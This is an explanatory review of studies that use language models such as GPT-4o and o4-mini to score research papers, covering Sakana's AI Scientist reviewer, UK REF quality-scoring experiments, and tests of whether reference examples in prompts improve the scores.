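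With the threshold at 6, balanced accuracy was 0.63 without the example and 0.65 with it. The margin of error on each figure is 0.04, so the ranges overlap. The example may still have helped. Because both versions reviewed the same 500 papers, a paper-by-paper comparison could detect a smaller difference, but Lu and colleagues don't report one.

### What the threshold changes

The threshold had a much larger effect than the example. With the example in the prompt, GPT-4o recommended accepting about 11% of the papers but gave about 42% a score that met the threshold, so it must have given roughly three papers in ten a "weak accept" score while recommending rejection. The instruction to reject when unsure probably explains some of this. Anyone using such a reviewer has to decide whether to follow the score or the recommendation.

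Suppose a conference receives 100 papers and 30 deserve acceptance. With the threshold at 6 and the example in the prompt, the reviewer accepts about 18 of the 30 good papers (61%) and 22 of the other 70 (31%), so more than half of its 40 acceptances are mistakes. If the conference follows GPT-4o's own verdict instead, it accepts about 7 good papers and 3 others. That is far fewer mistaken acceptances, but it leaves out 23 good papers. A second human committee would accept about 14 good papers and 12 others.

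The two versions have similar balanced accuracy, 0.65 with the threshold and 0.60 without it, but they behave quite differently. An editor looking for a few papers to highlight might prefer the harsh version, while someone who wants to avoid missing good work would prefer the lenient one.

Adjusting the threshold can also correct for a model's leniency or harshness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, accepted 95% of the papers that the conference had rejected. Lu and colleagues raised its threshold to 8, which increased its balanced accuracy from 0.52 to 0.59. The smaller GPT-4o-mini rejected 94% of the accepted papers, and a threshold of 6 brought its balanced accuracy to 0.59 as well. Both models still scored below GPT-4o, because changing the threshold can't correct a poor ranking of the papers.

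Choosing a threshold because it works well on the test papers makes the results look better than they would on new ones. Lu and colleagues mention no separate set of papers for choosing it. They justify GPT-4o's threshold of 6 as the form's "weak accept" and roughly the average score of accepted papers, a reason that doesn't depend on trying out every value. They clearly chose Claude's threshold of 8 in response to its scores. Whole-number scores allow only a few thresholds, so the advantage for GPT-4o is probably small, but a test on new papers would have shown whether it is.

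### The claim of human-level performance

Lu and colleagues describe the reviewer as near-human, with "superhuman" F1 scores and a human-level AUROC. The F1 score combines the share of the papers the reviewer accepted that deserved acceptance with the share of all good papers that it accepted. The reviewer's F1 was 0.57, compared with 0.49 for the second NeurIPS committee.

F1 is a poor basis for this claim because a lenient reviewer can score well on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet without a threshold accepted nearly everything, yet its F1 of 0.55 would also count as "superhuman". F1 also rises when a sample contains a larger share of accepted papers. That share was about 37% in the ICLR sample, compared with 27% in the NeurIPS sample behind the human figure. With the same error rates and a 37% share, the NeurIPS committee's F1 would be about 0.54, and most of the gap would disappear.

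The AUROC adds no evidence beyond balanced accuracy, because the two are equal for a reviewer that only accepts or rejects. The two columns in the 2024 results match for every version of every model. The favourable accuracy and F1 figures also come from different settings. GPT-4o reached 70% accuracy with its own verdicts, compared with 73% for human reviewers, but its F1 of 0.57 came from applying the threshold, which lowered its accuracy to 66%.

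Another argument concerns the scores themselves. The correlation between GPT-4o's score and the average score of a paper's human reviewers was 0.18, while the correlation between two individual human reviewers was only 0.14. Lu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o agrees with the average reviewer more closely than human reviewers agree with each other. But an average is easier to match than one person's score, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If two reviewers correlate at *r*, and all reviewers are equally noisy, one reviewer's correlation with the average of *k* others is

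*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* - 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.14, this gives 0.21 for an average of three reviewers and 0.23 for four. So on a fair comparison, an ordinary human reviewer would probably do slightly better than GPT-4o's 0.18, though all of these correlations are low.

The accepted and rejected papers were not quite comparable either. GPT-4o read the original submissions of rejected papers, but for accepted papers only the final version was available, revised after the authors had responded to reviewers. ICLR's template also labels final versions as published at the conference and submissions as under review, so unless the text extraction removed those lines, the prompt showed whether each paper had been accepted. The modest results suggest that GPT-4o made little use of any such clue, but the revisions alone could have helped it tell the two groups apart.

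The ICLR 2022 decisions also came before GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff. In a preliminary check, Lu and colleagues found that language models could not reproduce old reviews word for word when given the opening lines. But a model that has not memorised a paper's reviews could still have seen that the paper was published.

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) describes an outside test with ten human-written papers, five accepted and five rejected. The reviewer accepted only one paper, which was one of the five that had been rejected. Ten papers are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the result fits the harsh version of the reviewer, since the error rates for GPT-4o's own verdicts would lead to one or two acceptances out of ten on average.

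### The 2026 version

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the project's March 2026 article in *Nature*, replaces GPT-4o as the reviewer with o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. The new reviewer keeps the five parallel reviews and the area chair's summary, but drops the self-reflection, the reference example and the instruction to reject when unsure.

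They also address leakage directly by testing the reviewer on papers from before and after o4-mini's training cutoff.

| Reviewer | False acceptances | False rejections | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| o4-mini, ICLR 2025 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Second NeurIPS committee | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The drop from 0.69 to 0.66 could be a sign of leakage, but it is within the margins of error. Either way, the reviewer still worked for papers whose outcomes it could not have seen in training, which is the project's best evidence that such verdicts are informative. The comparison between final versions and original submissions remains a problem, and Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a longer version of their article, that it could bias the result.

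Sakana AI announced that the results suggest the reviewer is "as reliable as human reviewers" at scoring new papers. Its balanced accuracy does match the second committee's, but its two error rates are the reverse of the committee's. On the 2025 papers, o4-mini missed 17% of the accepted papers and wrongly accepted 52% of the rejected ones. Given 100 papers of which 30 deserve acceptance, close to ICLR's 2025 acceptance rate of 32%, it would accept 25 of the good papers and 36 of the others, so a selective conference could not use its verdicts as they stand.

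Some of this difference arises because the committees had a limited number of places to fill and o4-mini did not. The human figures also come from a different conference and set of submissions. Lu and colleagues concede in *Nature* that the comparison is therefore "not exact", and explain that no better one exists.

Yamada and colleagues compared accuracy on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers and found no significant gap between o4-mini and the human committee. With samples of this size, though, the margin of error on the difference is five to six percentage points in either direction, so the reviewer could be several points better or worse than a human committee without the test detecting it.

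### What examples and repeated reviews added

Yamada and colleagues also report an ablation study, which adds or removes one part of a system at a time to see what each contributes. All rows below use o4-mini, starting from the basic prompt with a single review.

| Version | False acceptances | False rejections | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Figures included | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
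| One round of self-reflection | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Two rounds of self-reflection | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| One example review | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Two example reviews | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Three reviews combined | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Five reviews combined | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.77 |

Giving the reviewer one example seems to raise its balanced accuracy by 0.01, while giving it two seems to lower it by 0.04. Both changes are much smaller than the margins of error, which are about 0.10 or more for every balanced accuracy here. Margins that wide suggest a sample of only about 100 papers.

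The balanced accuracies also have some extra noise, because the team calculated them after randomly discarding papers from the larger group. If we calculate balanced accuracy directly from the two error rates, it is 0.70 for the basic prompt and 0.69 with one example, so the small gain from adding an example becomes a small loss. The result for three combined reviews rises from 0.66 to 0.71.

Combining five reviews gave the best result, and Yamada and colleagues chose this version because it was the only one to improve every measure. Combining reviews could plausibly help by averaging out random variation. But the version that scored 0.77 in the ablation study scored only 0.69 on the 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024. Some of the apparent gain was probably luck, because choosing the best of many versions on a small sample tends to favor one that scored well by chance.

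Changing the model had a larger effect than any of these techniques. With the same basic prompt, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 0.54, compared with 0.72 for o4-mini. GPT-4o rejected 88% of the accepted papers, so its lower accuracy may be partly due to harshness rather than an inability to tell good papers from bad ones. The 2024 test partly corrected for this by applying a threshold to GPT-4o's scores, but the ablation study used its accept-or-reject decisions.

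Adding one sentence to the prompt could change the verdicts just as much. When the team told o4-mini to accept papers if it was unsure, it accepted 88% of the papers the conference had rejected and all of the ones it had accepted. When they told it to reject papers if it was unsure, false acceptances fell to 18% and false rejections rose to 41%. Those rates are close to the human committee's, and slightly better overall. Yamada and colleagues did not consider this a meaningful improvement over the basic prompt, because balanced accuracy hardly changed, but it would be a large improvement for a conference with few places.

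The right standard also depends on the venue. The team submitted three machine-written papers to an ICLR workshop, a smaller event that accepted 70% of submissions. With the usual prompt, the automated reviewer rated all three below the standard for a main conference. After the team adapted the prompt to workshop standards, it rated one paper good enough to accept, the same one that human reviewers had scored high enough for acceptance. With only three papers, this agreement could easily be a coincidence.

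### Scores for the machine-written papers

The reviewer was originally used to score The AI Scientist's own papers, and those scores depended heavily on the version. In 2024, Lu and colleagues reported that the system could produce papers that the GPT-4o reviewer scored above the acceptance threshold of a top conference. The highest score among the papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data, was a 6. Yamada and colleagues report new scores for what appear to be almost the same papers, since the numbers of ideas and the costs match and the numbers of finished papers differ by at most three per model.

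| Model that wrote the papers | Average (highest) score, 2024 | Average (highest) score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.82 (6) | 2.97 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 3.70 (5) | 2.81 (3) |
| DeepSeek Coder | 3.32 (5) | 2.61 (3) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.30 (3) | 1.30 (2) |

Both versions put the four models in the same order, but no diffusion paper reached 6 in 2026. The order is therefore better supported than the claim that any of these papers met a conference's standard.

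In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues rely on such comparisons when they report that The AI Scientist's papers improve as newer models write them. A reviewer that often makes errors can still detect a difference between group averages, provided its errors don't favour one group. But newer models may also write more polished prose, and a reviewer that rewards polish would score their papers higher even if the research were no better.

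## Scoring journal articles against the UK's national research criteria

The experts who work for the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) grade research that is mostly already published, whereas conference reviewers decide whether to accept a paper. Universities submit their best work to the REF every few years, and the grades help determine where about £2 billion a year of research funding goes. In the 2021 round, expert panels graded 185,594 pieces of work, mostly journal articles, from 1* to 4*.

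Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, and colleagues have turned the panels' guidelines into prompts for GPT-4o and related models. Unlike the rubric in the heart-disease study, theirs describes every level of the scale. They compare the model's scores with expert grades rather than with whether the article was published.

### The rubric and the prompt

The experts judge originality, significance and rigour, and combine them into one grade. Originality is how important and innovative the contribution is. Significance is the influence the work has had, or could have, on scholarship, policy or practice. Rigour covers the coherence of the work and the soundness of its methods, sources and theories. The guidelines define each grade and list signs to look for. This is a shortened version of the wording for the panel that covers the arts, humanities and information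 science.

| Grade | Definition | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 4* | World-leading | Essential point of reference, profound influence, outstandingly novel |
| 3* | Internationally excellent, but short of the highest standard | Important point of reference, considerable influence, significantly novel |
| 2* | Recognised internationally | Recognised point of reference, some influence, incremental advance |
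| 1* | Recognised nationally | Identifiable contribution within existing approaches, minor influence |

These descriptions still rely heavily on the reader's judgment, since only someone who knows the field can tell an important point of reference from an essential one. The prompt also has no grade for a study with a fatal flaw, because even 1* requires an identifiable contribution. The lack of such a grade would matter for preprints, though it matters little for articles that universities chose as their best.

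Thelwall prints the full prompt in *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models*. It casts the model as an academic expert, reproduces the guidelines almost word for word, and asks for a score with detailed reasons for each criterion, but includes no reference examples. The article's title and abstract follow, and the model writes a short report. A program then finds the overall score in the report, or averages the three separate scores if there is no overall one.

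Thelwall also tried six shorter prompts, but the full guidelines worked best. A brief prompt that did not ask for reasons did worst by far. Even a two-sentence prompt that asked for reasons did better. Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to return only its five marks for each heart-disease preprint, which may have made the marks less accurate.

### Fifty-one papers by one author

Thelwall (2024), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research quality?*, began with 51 of his own articles, which he had graded on the REF scale. He gave ChatGPT-4 the full articles. Its scores from a single run correlated with his grades at only 0.20, but averaging 15 runs for each article raised the correlation to 0.51.

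In July 2024 he scored the same articles again through the API, this time with 30 runs each. The table shows the rank correlation between the averaged scores and his grades. "Full text" here excludes tables, figures and references.

| Model | Input | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Title only | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Full text | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Title and abstract | 0.65 |
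| GPT-4o-mini | Title and abstract | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | Title and abstract | 0.67 |

Thelwall had never shown his grades to anyone or uploaded them to an AI system, so the models can't have learned them in training. But one person wrote and graded every paper, and another expert might have graded them differently. The set also included papers that journals had rejected and papers he never submitted, and a wide spread of quality makes ranking easier. With only 51 papers, the margin of error around the 0.67 stretches from about 0.5 to 0.8, so the differences between the three models mean very little.

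### Abstracts against full text

The most surprising result is that the full text did not help, though the evidence for this was thin at first. Thelwall compared full text and abstracts within one model only for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4o, and the gap between 0.60 and 0.65 is small. He also cites the lower correlation in his first study, where ChatGPT-4 received the full articles. But that study used a different model through the web version of ChatGPT, so the input may not be the reason.

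*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o's scores with departmental ratings of 58 articles by staff of Sheffield's Information School. Two colleagues had reviewed each article in private, and a senior team had then agreed on one of four quality levels. Langfeldt and colleagues scored each article 30 times with gpt-4o-2024-11-20, the same snapshot as in the heart-disease study. The scores correlated moderately with the ratings whether GPT-4o received the abstract or the full text. The full text raised the scores but didn't improve the ranking, and the sample was too small to show which input was better.

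Langfeldt and colleagues offer several explanations. Language models can have trouble finding what matters in a long document. They may also make false matches, for example by counting an article's criticism of earlier work against the article itself. A third possibility is that abstracts of published articles summarise claims that have already passed peer review. If that is the main reason, abstracts will be a poorer guide to preprints, whose claims no reviewer has checked.

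A model that ranks papers equally well without their methods sections can't be getting much of its accuracy from checking the methods. Abstracts rarely contain enough detail for that, which is why Langfeldt and colleagues call the scores guesses. They also found a review, written from an abstract alone, in which GPT-4o asked for details about the participants and the coding of the data that the full article provided.

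The model probably relies on the authors' own account of what they did and why it matters. This can be informative, since people who do good research may also describe it well, and a busy human assessor may rely on the abstract too. But authors who knew that a model would score their abstracts could easily exaggerate their claims without changing the research.

### Why averaging coarse scores gives a finer ranking

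GPT-4o usually gives a whole number, and for most articles that number is 3. One run therefore produces a great many ties. Repeated runs separate the tied papers because they show how often the model gives a different score. Suppose it scores three papers 30 times each:

| Paper | Runs giving 2* | Runs giving 3* | Runs giving 4* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 24 | 0 | 2.80 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 0 | 3.00 |
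| C | 0 | 21 | 9 | 3.30 |

Each paper's most common score is 3*. With one run per paper, A and C would tie 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7), but the averages put the three papers in a clear order.

Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, suggest that averaging works because it reveals the probabilities the model assigns to the possible scores. The API can also report those probabilities directly. In one example, GPT-4o-mini gave an article 3*, with a probability of about 99.7% for "3" and 0.3% for "2". Weighting each score by its probability gives 2.997. On 96,800 REF articles, this method ranked the articles slightly better than the usual averaging. Asking the model to write a percentage for each grade worked much worse.

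This is also a reason not to set the temperature very low. At temperature zero, papers A, B and C would all get 3* nearly every time, and averaging would add nothing. Some models have the same problem at their normal settings. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash returned a 3 in 95.2% of 1,740 runs when Langfeldt and colleagues gave it PDFs.

Averaging reduces random variation but not consistent bias. If a model overrates ambitious abstracts, it will do so in most of the 30 runs, and their average score will also be too high.

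### From the model's scale to the human scale

Averaged scores fall in a narrow band, so a difference of 0.3 can be large. Linear regression stretches them to fit the human scale by finding the straight line that best predicts the human grades from the model's averages. For GPT-4o on the 51 abstracts, the line was

predicted grade = 2.05 × average score - 3.4

Papers A, B and C would get predicted grades of about 2.3, 2.8 and 3.4. Their order stays the same because the line slopes upward. However, a paper that scored 4 in every run would get a predicted grade of 4.8, which is above the maximum of 4.

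A rank correlation of 0.67 is evidence that GPT-4o puts papers in roughly the order an expert would, but the evidence that its score for a particular paper is right is poor. In Thelwall's test, the model's raw averages were off by a mean of 0.62 of a grade, which regression reduced to 0.50. Giving every paper the average human grade of 2.75 would have given an error of about 0.72. The true error after regression is probably larger than 0.50, because Thelwall fitted the line to the same 51 papers he tested it on. He concludes that the scores are too inaccurate to use in peer review, hiring or promotion.

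The scores that Langfeldt and colleagues published for individual papers show that a single score can be very wrong. Working from abstracts, GPT-4o gave an average of exactly 3.00 both to an article that the school had placed at its lowest level and to one at its highest. With the full text, another pair from the lowest and highest levels tied at 3.17. A regression line cannot separate the articles in either pair, because it gives the same output for the same input. Langfeldt and colleagues found that no score from any of the models could identify the human rating with certainty.

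### Thirty-four fields

Both sets of papers came from information science. Thelwall and Yaghi (2024, *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*) tested other subjects using the 2021 REF results, which cover 34 fields. The REF destroyed the grades of individual articles, so they used the average grade of the department that submitted each article instead. In most fields they took 100 articles from the highest-scoring departments and 100 from the lowest, and scored each abstract 30 times with GPT-4o-mini.

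The rank correlation was positive in 33 fields and negative only in clinical medicine (-0.12). The positive correlations ranged from 0.08 in philosophy to 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, and tended to be weakest in the arts and humanities.

The highest of these figures probably overstate how well the model judges quality. Comparing only the best and worst departments makes ranking easier, and the two groups can differ in subject as well as quality. In psychology, the top articles came from Imperial College London and were mostly neuroscience, such as a study of nerve regeneration in rodents. The articles from the lowest-scoring departments included one on psychotherapists working remotely during the pandemic. A model that gave laboratory science higher scores regardless of quality would have done very well on this sample.

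Leakage is another possibility, because the departments' results are public. But to use them, the model would have to identify the submitting department from the article's title and abstract. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) cites earlier tests in which ChatGPT could rarely do this or even name the journal.

 

A direct lookup is therefore unlikely, and the private grades in the two information-science studies rule it out there.

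Thelwall (2025), in *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations*, avoided the problem of extreme departments by scoring 107,212 REF articles from departments of every standard. He ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini five times on each abstract. Across all the articles, the rank correlation with the departmental averages was 0.420 for GPT-4o and 0.416 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.223 for an indicator based on early citations. GPT-4o's correlation was positive in every field except classics, which had very few articles. The overall figures combine all fields, so they may partly reflect differences between subjects. Within the field that includes information science, the correlation was only about 0.2.

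The two models were so close in accuracy that price matters more. GPT-4o cost ten times as much per run as GPT-4o-mini, and averaging two GPT-4o-mini runs ranked articles better than one GPT-4o run, at a fifth of the cost. Combining all ten scores from both models gave the best result, 0.444, probably because it averaged more runs.

Even a perfect reviewer would not reach a correlation of 1 in these tests, because the quality of papers varies within each department. Thelwall also divides each correlation by the one between the experts' grades and the departmental averages. The result estimates how well the model's scores correlate with the grades of individual articles, but only if the model's errors are unrelated to the department. In one field the result was above 1, which is impossible for a correlation, so the assumption fails in at least that field.

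### Clinical medicine

The negative result for clinical medicine turned out to be an accident of sampling. 

*Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (2024), a study of bias by age, country and length, had already raised this possibility after finding a positive link between the model's scores and citations in medicine.

*Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT* (Thelwall, Jiang and Bath, 2025) then scored 9,872 clinical medicine articles from the REF. The correlation with departmental averages was 0.134 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.153 for GPT-4o, against a maximum of 0.226 for the experts' own grades. Two unusual departments explain the earlier result. Leicester had the highest REF average but one of the lowest from the model, while Warwick had the second-lowest REF average but the second-highest from the model. With about 80 articles each, these departments could easily dominate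 a sample of 200.

GPT-4o-mini seems to reward claims of importance, which would explain why these two departments stood out and is more worrying than the sampling. It tended to give low scores to articles in the leading medical journals. Leicester's articles appeared most often in two of these, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, which print dry abstracts that report what happened to the patients. Warwick's appeared most often in *eLife*, a journal of general biology and medicine whose abstracts sometimes state outright why the work is new and important.

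The wording of the abstracts fits this explanation. "Here", usually from phrases like "here we show that", appeared in 45% of the higher-scoring abstracts and 18% of the lower-scoring ones. For "patient", the figures were 28% and 47%. The very lowest-scoring papers tended to be patient studies with negative results, such as a trial in which a cancer drug given with radiotherapy caused severe side effects.

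A systematic reviewer needs those studies. If GPT-4o treats heart-disease preprints the same way, weighting studies by its scores would bias a review towards treatments that appear to work. Yang and colleagues gave it full texts and reference examples, so the bias may be weaker in their setup, but they did not test for it.

Thelwall and colleagues also tested whether a harsher prompt would help. They told GPT-4o-mini to be a "draconian" expert, allowed half points, and added that research directly affecting human health is particularly valuable. The average score fell only from 3.55 to 3.47, and the correlation fell from 0.134 to 0.117. This suggests that asking for a "highly stringent" reviewer, as the heart-disease prompt does, may not help either.

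### Manuscripts before peer review

REF articles have already passed peer review, and universities have picked them as their best. Preprints have had neither check. In *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes*, Thelwall and Yaghi (2024) scored papers closer to preprints, the manuscripts originally submitted to three venues with public reviews. They took 250 from each, adapted each venue's reviewer guidelines into a prompt, and averaged the scores from 30 runs of GPT-4o-mini. The table gives rank correlations with the human reviewers.

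| Venue | What reviewers judged | Title and abstract | Effect of full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2017 | Overall score | 0.38 | Rose to 0.46 |
| SciPost Physics | Validity | 0.25 | Fell |
| SciPost Physics | Originality | 0.25 | No change |
| SciPost Physics | Significance | 0.20 | No change |
| SciPost Physics | Clarity | 0.08 | Rose |
| F1000Research | Recommendation | 0.00 | Rose to 0.09 |

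So the full text can help, at least at ICLR. For SciPost Physics, Thelwall and Yaghi had only 104 usable full texts, in LaTeX, the code physicists use to typeset equations. It makes sense that a model can judge clarity better from the whole paper. The drop for validity is odd, since validity should depend most on the details. The equations or the code may have confused the model.

The scores were useless for F1000Research, which is the closest of the three to a preprint server because it posts manuscripts online before reviewers see them. Reviewers there choose between approving a paper, approving it with reservations and not approving it. Thelwall and Yaghi picked 250 papers, split equally among five levels of human approval. Given the full text, GPT-4o-mini chose the middle option so consistently that 244 of the papers had the same average score.

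On ICLR 2017 papers, the model ranked submissions moderately well but scored them far too high, averaging 8.04 against the reviewers' 5.66. The correlation of 0.38 is about twice the 0.18 that Lu and colleagues found for GPT-4o on ICLR 2022 papers, but the 2017 sample had an unusually wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Thelwall and Yaghi advise journals that want to sort submissions this way to pilot the method on their own manuscripts first.

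## Tests of whether reference examples improve the scores

Thelwall's prompts describe every grade in words and include no reference examples. The heart-disease prompt instead relies on one good and one bad paper as examples. Several experiments have compared prompts with and without examples, mostly using models other than GPT-4o. The gains from examples are smaller and less consistent than OpenAI's advice to include them might suggest.

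### What an example could change

A reference example could correct a model's leniency. Suppose a model gives four manuscripts 6, 7, 8 and 9, and human reviewers give them 3, 4, 5 and 6. Given an example marked 4 that it would have scored 7, the model might lower its scores by about three points. That would remove the leniency but leave the manuscripts in the same order, so the rank correlation would not improve.

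Examples could also spread out the scores. A model that gives nearly every manuscript a 7 produces many ties, and showing it one paper scored 2 and another scored 9 might lead it to use more of the scale. This improves the ranking only if the manuscripts that move down are the weaker ones.

The examples may instead pull every score towards their own. Language models continue the patterns in their prompts, so a prompt full of 3s may produce more 3s whatever the manuscript is like. People's estimates similarly drift towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring.

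### Which papers to show

Thelwall and Mohammadi (2026), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, considered giving the model one 1* and one 4* article as examples, which is close to the good and bad pair in the heart-disease prompt. They decided against it because most articles get 3* or 4*, and those examples do little to help the model tell the two grades apart. A 3* and a 4* article would have given the model no example of weak work, so they used four examples, one for each grade.

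Adding more examples may not help much. *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?* (2025), an analysis of the literature on leading models across many kinds of task, suggests that having examples matters more than how many there are.

The examples can be the same for every manuscript, drawn at random, or chosen for their similarity to the manuscript. They can be whole papers or just abstracts. Whole papers contain the methods but make the prompt much longer. The field of the examples also matters, since it is hard to judge a survey of nurses by comparing it with a laboratory study.

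### Four examples and 2,780 articles

Thelwall and Mohammadi tested their four examples on 2,780 medical, health and life-science articles from the REF. Each example had a title, an abstract and a grade. They found two articles per grade outside the test set in each of six fields, and picked one of the two at random for each prompt. The models ranged from GPT-4o to small ones that run on an ordinary computer, and included several reasoning models like o4-mini.

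They compared the scores with the average grade of the submitting department and with grades that Thelwall had given each article himself. Neither benchmark is very good, partly because Thelwall isn't an expert in any of the six fields, but they have different weaknesses.

Examples improved the rank correlation in nine of ten comparisons with the departmental averages and in six of ten with Thelwall's grades. If examples made no difference, nine or more improvements would occur about 1% of the time, and six or more about 38% of the time. The nine improvements are weaker evidence than they would be from independent comparisons, because all ten comparisons used the same articles and the same pool of examples. Thelwall and Mohammadi call the evidence for examples weak. By contrast, averaging five scores per article did better than a single score in all 16 comparisons.

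Although every prompt with examples included a 1* article, adding examples did not tend to lower the average score, and the averaged scores rarely went much below 3*. With examples, the models tended to give a wider range of scores to the same article, slightly wider for Qwen3 and much wider for Llama 4 Scout.

The examples changed from run to run, so the five scores in each average came from five slightly different prompts. Thelwall and Mohammadi think this variety may have contributed more to the gains than anything the models learned from the examples. Using the same four examples in all five runs would have tested this idea.

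The written reports also give reasons for doubt. Qwen3 often compared the article with the examples, as intended, but the comparisons could be far-fetched. It compared a study relevant to forest management with one on flatworms, and a new dental material with the discovery of a genetic cause of a disorder. DeepSeek R1 made a more sensible comparison when the article was a large trial with a negative result and one of the examples resembled it. But its report gave the negative result as one reason the trial fell short of world-leading, which is the same bias that worried us in clinical medicine.

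Llama 4 Scout and Magistral sometimes mistakenly scored all five articles, including the examples. Gemma 3 27B apparently never mentioned the examples, though its correlation was among those that rose most. Its reports did change in style, with the word "evaluation" appearing in 98% of them without examples and 49% with examples. Examples can therefore affect the output even when it contains no visible comparison.

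### Fixed, random and similar examples

In *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how they chose the examples. They used biomedical articles from H1 Connect, a service where experts recommend published papers. In one task, eight language models had to distinguish articles with at least three recommendations from unrecommended articles in the same journal issues. In the other, the models predicted whether an expert had rated a recommended article good, very good or exceptional. They received only titles and abstracts.

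Each prompt with examples included six, which were either the same every time, drawn at random, or the most similar to the target article. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model that is a reasonable stand-in for GPT-4o because the two ranked REF articles almost equally well.

| GPT-4o-mini | Recommended or not | Three-level rating |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 53.3% | 34.6% |
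| No examples | 64.6% | 36.3% |
| Same six examples | 64.2% | 33.2% |
| Six random examples | 63.6% | 34.7% |
| Six most similar examples | 66.9% | 37.5% |
| Fine-tuned model | 84.0% | 46.3% |

In tests by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, only similar examples helped GPT-4o-mini, by 2.3 percentage points on the first task and 1.2 on the second. The fixed set, which is the closest to the heart-disease prompt, made it slightly worse on the first task and no better than guessing on the second. These results don't fit their claim that all three kinds of example consistently beat having none on the first task.

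Other models gained more from the fixed examples. On the first task, GPT-5 rose from 68.5% to 71.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from 54.0% to 67.1%. Gemini had rejected far too many articles without examples, so it had the most to gain from a correction to its standards. Six of the eight models improved with the fixed set, but GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek R1 did not, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

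Similar examples may improve a model's accuracy without helping it judge quality. If experts recommend many papers on a fashionable subject, most of the six nearest neighbours of a new paper on that subject will be recommended ones, and a model can improve its accuracy by following the majority. Shen and colleagues (2026) tested open-source models on transplant papers and also found that adding retrieved text to the prompt was the most effective strategy.

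Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself using labelled cases, had a much larger effect than any set of examples. It used 7,625 articles for the first task and 12,000 for the second. Titles and abstracts evidently contain information about experts' recommendations that GPT-4o-mini doesn't learn to use from six examples. But a model may also learn which subjects experts like from thousands of labelled articles.

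### Similar papers that made the scores worse

Showing GPT-4o-mini similar papers as examples did not help it score conference submissions. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had the model score 232 ICLR 2025 submissions from their titles and abstracts. In one version of the prompt, they added the three most similar papers from a set of 100 ICLR 2024 submissions, with their average review scores. They chose those 100 because each paper's reviewers had all given it the same score, which should make that score a dependable reference point.

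The rank correlation with human scores was 0.422 without reference examples and 0.369 with them. GPT-4o also scored more leniently with the examples, at 2.51 points above the human average compared with 2.13 without them.

Reference examples did not change GPT-4o-mini's score for one rejected paper, which proposed a way to map the development of a scientific field. All three reviewers gave the paper 1 out of 10. GPT-4o-mini gave it 7 without examples and 7 again when given three reference papers with scores of 5, 3 and 3. Its explanation included the caveat that the paper might not be as innovative as the best reference paper, which had scored 5.

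Huang and Zhou mainly blame the narrow range of the reference scores. None of the 100 papers scored above 8, and the average score of the three papers in a prompt varied much less than the scores of the test papers (standard deviations of 0.93 and 2.16). The examples therefore showed GPT-4o-mini only a small part of the scale.

The prompt with examples may also have done worse because it listed the score bands without describing them. The prompt without examples described each band; 3–4, for instance, meant significant issues and a limited contribution. So the experiment partly compares reference papers with a written rubric.

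The drop in correlation is also small enough to be due to chance, since both figures come from single runs on 232 papers. In the same study, averaging five scores per paper without examples had a larger effect, raising the correlation from 0.396 to 0.482.

Huang and Zhou also showed GPT-4o-mini five unscored papers at once and asked it to score each one. This let the model compare manuscripts, which GPT-4o could not do in the heart-disease study. The average correlation over three runs was 0.388, no better than when papers were scored separately. Papers near the top of the list tended to get higher scores, even when the order was random. If order also matters for reference examples, putting the bad paper before the good one could change the scores.

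### Completed score sheets instead of papers

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A quasi-experimental analysis of capabilities and limitations of generative AI*, tested GPT-4o along with Claude 3, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2, Qwen2.5, Doubao-pro, Hunyuan-large and DeepSeek-V3. The study comes from library and information science, but the models scored student writing rather than research papers. The sample was 600 short texts in Chinese, written by 100 master's students on six set topics. The texts were new and unpublished, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

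The models gave marks from 0 to 100 on five dimensions. The two examples in the few-shot prompt were completed score sheets with a comment for each mark, one for an excellent piece of work and one for a mediocre one. Neither included a text, so they could show a model what a review looks like but not what kind of writing deserves 95 for novelty.

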